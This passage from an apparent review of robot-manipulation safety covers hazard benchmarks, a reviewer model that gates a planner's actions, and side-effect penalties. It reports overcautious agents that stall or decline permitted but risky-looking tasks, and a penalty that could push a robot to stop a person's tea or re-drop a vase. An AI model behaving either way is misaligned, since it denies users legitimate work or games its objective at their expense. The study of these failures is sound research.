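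*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour on a larger benchmark, RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. In one group of tasks, the robot can avoid the hazard and still do what the user asked, for instance by carrying the cup around the laptop. A run counts as a success only if the robot does both. In another group, the hazard appears partway through, as when a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell to put in it. A program the model wrote before the cat arrived would still drop the dumbbell in unless it kept checking the basket.

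In these tests, Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Across six models, the share of harmful runs ranged from 9% to 77%. These figures also cover tasks with planted malicious instructions, so they don't measure how often the models missed an unstated constraint.

### Do the models know about the danger?

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test what it calls semantic safety. The term covers the innumerable common-sense constraints of working around people (*Gemini Robotics 1.5*, 2025). *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which is based on injury reports from US hospitals. Generative models turned these reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos, and people supplied the correct answers.

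When Jindal and colleagues described a scene in words and asked which injury was most likely, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right 92.3% of the time on average. The models were worse at judging how an action would change the risk, with a top score of 74%. They also recognised risks less well in video than in text, with scores 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5.

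So by September 2025, leading models could already identify many household dangers, at least when a question directed them to the risk. A robot's user doesn't ask about the risk; the instruction is about a cup, and the laptop is one of many objects in the image. ArmedAgent's results may therefore come from a failure to apply knowledge rather than a lack of it. Nobody has confirmed this by asking the same models about the same scenes.

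ASIMOV also tests how well a model applies a stated constraint. The prompt gives a limit, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and the model has to point to suitable objects in an image. Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues then used 200 examples to train a model to list every object and mark it as allowed or forbidden before answering. This model broke the limit less often than all the others. A fixed routine for checking each object may help more than free-form reasoning.

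Newer models do much better with stated rules. In July 2026 Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's steps and leaves the movements to other software. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports large gains in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a post on a customer-support software company's blog, lists Google's figures. ER 2 scored 97.9% on following safety instructions, compared with 47.2% for its predecessor, 95.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 91.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests give little evidence about whether a model would think of a rule that nobody stated.

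Google's latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, addresses that question more directly. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), ASIMOV-Agentic measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Google's announcements give no scores for it and refer readers to a separate safety report.

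### Deriving rules from the scene

Engineers can write general principles instead of listing every pair of objects that should be kept apart. A principle such as "keep liquids away from electronics" covers the laptop without naming it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark, calls a set of such principles a constitution and puts it at the start of the model's prompt. One generated constitution's alignment score on the benchmark rose from 68.7% to 80.6% after software amended it. The model still has to identify when a principle applies, and nothing forces it to comply.

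Zhu and colleagues add enforcement with a system also called LEASH, which gives the same safety policy to the planner and a second model. The second model reviews each proposed action, using the instruction and current camera images, and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The robot acts only if the score is above a threshold. The second model also reviews the instruction at the start, and steps such as pouring or opening the gripper just before they happen. A general-purpose language model took about 20 seconds per review, so the researchers switched to a faster kind of model that only outputs scores or choices.

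LEASH reduced harm with all six planners, and four of them caused no harm on the real arm. The planner can't override a rejection, but the review depends on a second model's judgement of images, and that model can miss a hazard too.

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* instead turns inferred constraints into geometry:

1. Software builds a 3D map from camera images and labels each object.
2. GPT-4o answers separate questions about the item in the gripper and each object nearby. It judges whether holding the item above, under or around the object would be unsafe, whether the robot should take extra care near the object, and whether the gripper may rotate. The system repeats the questions about position and takes the majority answer.
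3. Software converts the answers into limits on motion. To forbid the space above a laptop, it copies the laptop's outline to a height beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth shape around both.
4. A control barrier filter keeps the gripper out of that shape and corrects the motion 45 times per second.

The researchers tested this while a person steered the arm. With a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm broke at least one constraint 59% of the time without a filter and 42% of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the full system, it never broke one. The researchers counted only violations of constraints that the system itself had derived, so this result shows that enforcement worked but doesn't show whether GPT-4o identified every constraint that mattered.

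The researchers measured GPT-4o's answers separately, against a set of more than 50 correct constraints. When GPT-4o answered one question at a time, it found 99% of them, and 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. When it had to list all the constraints at once, these figures fell to 78% and 29%. The researchers kept adjusting the prompt until the results on their validation data were good enough, so the system may do less well in a new kitchen.

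The 60% figure means the system added two unnecessary constraints for every three correct ones. This can happen even if nearly every answer is right. The system checks twelve spatial relationships for each object, so a scene with 17 objects requires 204 questions about each item the robot picks up. Suppose the right answer is "unsafe" for five of them, and GPT-4o gets all five right. If it also wrongly answers "unsafe" to three or four of the other 199, only about 60% of the resulting constraints are correct.

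The method also depends on correct labels. For example, the label "cup of water" already gives GPT-4o the information that the cup isn't empty, which a camera may not be able to detect.

### Penalising side effects

A robot would need fewer specific rules if it tried to leave everything outside its task as it was. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discuss this idea in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with the example of a robot that knocks over a vase because the vase is in its path. One remedy they consider is to subtract a penalty for changing the environment:

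score = task reward − λ × d(s, b)

Here s is the actual state, b is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and λ is the weight of the penalty. SafeLIBERO's one-millimetre rule is a similar comparison for one chosen obstacle, and the penalty extends it to everything in the room.

If the baseline is the state of the room when the robot starts, which is the obvious choice, changes that people make also count against the robot. If somebody drinks a cup of tea while the robot is working, the room departs from the baseline, and the robot can improve its score by stopping them.

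Designers can instead compare the outcome with the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. This requires a prediction, and it can give the robot a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the task is to catch a vase rolling off a table. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot can collect its reward for the catch and then reduce its penalty by dropping the vase.

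Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the robot has caught the vase, the baseline is an intact vase. But past mistakes also become part of the baseline, so a robot that has left a tap running gets no credit for turning it off.

The weight is hard to choose because useful work also changes things. Suppose that a task is worth 10 points, d is the number of objects moved, and a detour around a vase costs 0.5 points. If the robot does nothing, it scores zero. It could have to move either one book or twenty dishes:

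| Weight λ | Moving one book | Clearing twenty dishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Hits the vase (9.2, against 9.1 for the detour) | Hits the vase (1.6, against 1.5) |
| 0.6 | Takes the detour (8.9, against 8.8) | Does nothing (0, against −2.5 for the detour) |

No single value of the penalty weight λ makes the robot do both jobs and spare the vase. The robot takes the detour only if λ is above 0.5, but at those values clearing the dishes is no longer worth the penalty. Designers could exempt the changes that a task requires from the penalty, but someone would have to specify those changes for each task.

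A better measure of difference helps. Krakovna and colleagues penalise an action for making other states harder to reach. The robot can put a book back, but it can't restore a broken vase, so breaking the vase costs much more. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise changes in how well the robot could pursue a set of other goals:

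penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no action)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the robot could do at goal i after taking action a in state s. Both groups first tested their methods in small grid worlds, where software can calculate these values. A kitchen has far too many states for that, so a robot would have to estimate the values.

A penalty for changing the robot's surroundings doesn't directly forbid carrying water over a laptop, even if it measures change well. If nothing spills, the laptop is unchanged and the penalty is zero. To avoid the risk, the robot has to predict that the water might spill and damage the laptop, which again requires it to notice the hazard.

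### Asking the user

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person what to do. A language model lists possible next steps as multiple-choice options and gives each a probability. If a user says "put the bowl in the microwave" and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, each bowl becomes an option.

KnowNo sets its threshold using example situations with known correct answers. Suppose there are 99 examples and the designers accept an error rate of 10%. For each example, the software calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. It then takes the 90th smallest result, q. In a new situation, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If it keeps exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks for help.

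This technique, called conformal prediction, guarantees that

P(correct option ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but poor probabilities lead to larger sets and therefore more questions. The guarantee also requires new situations to come from the same distribution as the examples, which may not be true if the robot moves to a different household.

The guarantee is also an average over situations. If 5% of them contain a hidden hazard and the robot confidently makes the wrong choice in every one, the overall coverage can still be 95%. A choice counts as correct if the person who labelled the examples marked it correct. If they marked "put the cup on the coaster" as correct without thinking about the laptop, the guarantee covers a choice that leads to harm. It also doesn't cover how the robot then moves, since a route over the laptop and a route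 around it both carry out the same option.

Asking helps most when the user knows something the robot doesn't, such as which bowl to use. In ArmedAgent's robustness tasks, the user hasn't noticed the danger either. If the robot asks "Shall I put the cup on the coaster?", the user will probably say yes. A useful question would mention the laptop, but the model can write that question only if it has noticed the danger. The same applies to Thea, the harness by Wang and colleagues, where the model chooses whether to call a tool for talking to the user.

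Questions could be more useful for checking which of a model's already proposed constraints are needed. A system that finds nearly all the right constraints but adds unnecessary ones could ask, "May I carry water over this notebook?" and store the answer.

### When the robot infers too many constraints

A robot that won't carry water past anything water could damage can't serve a drink at most desks. In one small user study, though, the filter from *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* didn't slow people down. They moved 132 bottles per hour with it and 120 without it.

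Frequent checks also give a system more chances to stop unnecessarily. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of harmless actions and a task has 20 actions, about a third of harmless tasks will have at least one action rejected. The planner can propose another action, so these tasks don't all fail, but they take longer. A more lenient reviewer would interrupt fewer tasks but let more harmful actions through.

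Zhu and colleagues observed that some models were too cautious with the real arm when people were present, and stalled, though they proceeded smoothly in similar simulated scenes. On two of the real-arm tasks, four models never completed the task safely, and in many runs the robot didn't start to handle the object. In *IS-Bench*, similarly, telling agents to identify risks first made them meet more safety conditions but complete fewer tasks.

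*AgentBoundary* (2026) measured the problem in agents that operate software tools rather than robots. Its 4,000 tasks include forbidden ones that look routine and permitted ones that look risky. GPT-5.5 behaved safely in 99.5% of the first kind but completed only 28.7% of the second. Robots also face permitted requests that look risky, such as handing someone a knife to cut bread. ArmedAgent can't detect this failure, because an agent that declined every request would get a perfect robustness score.
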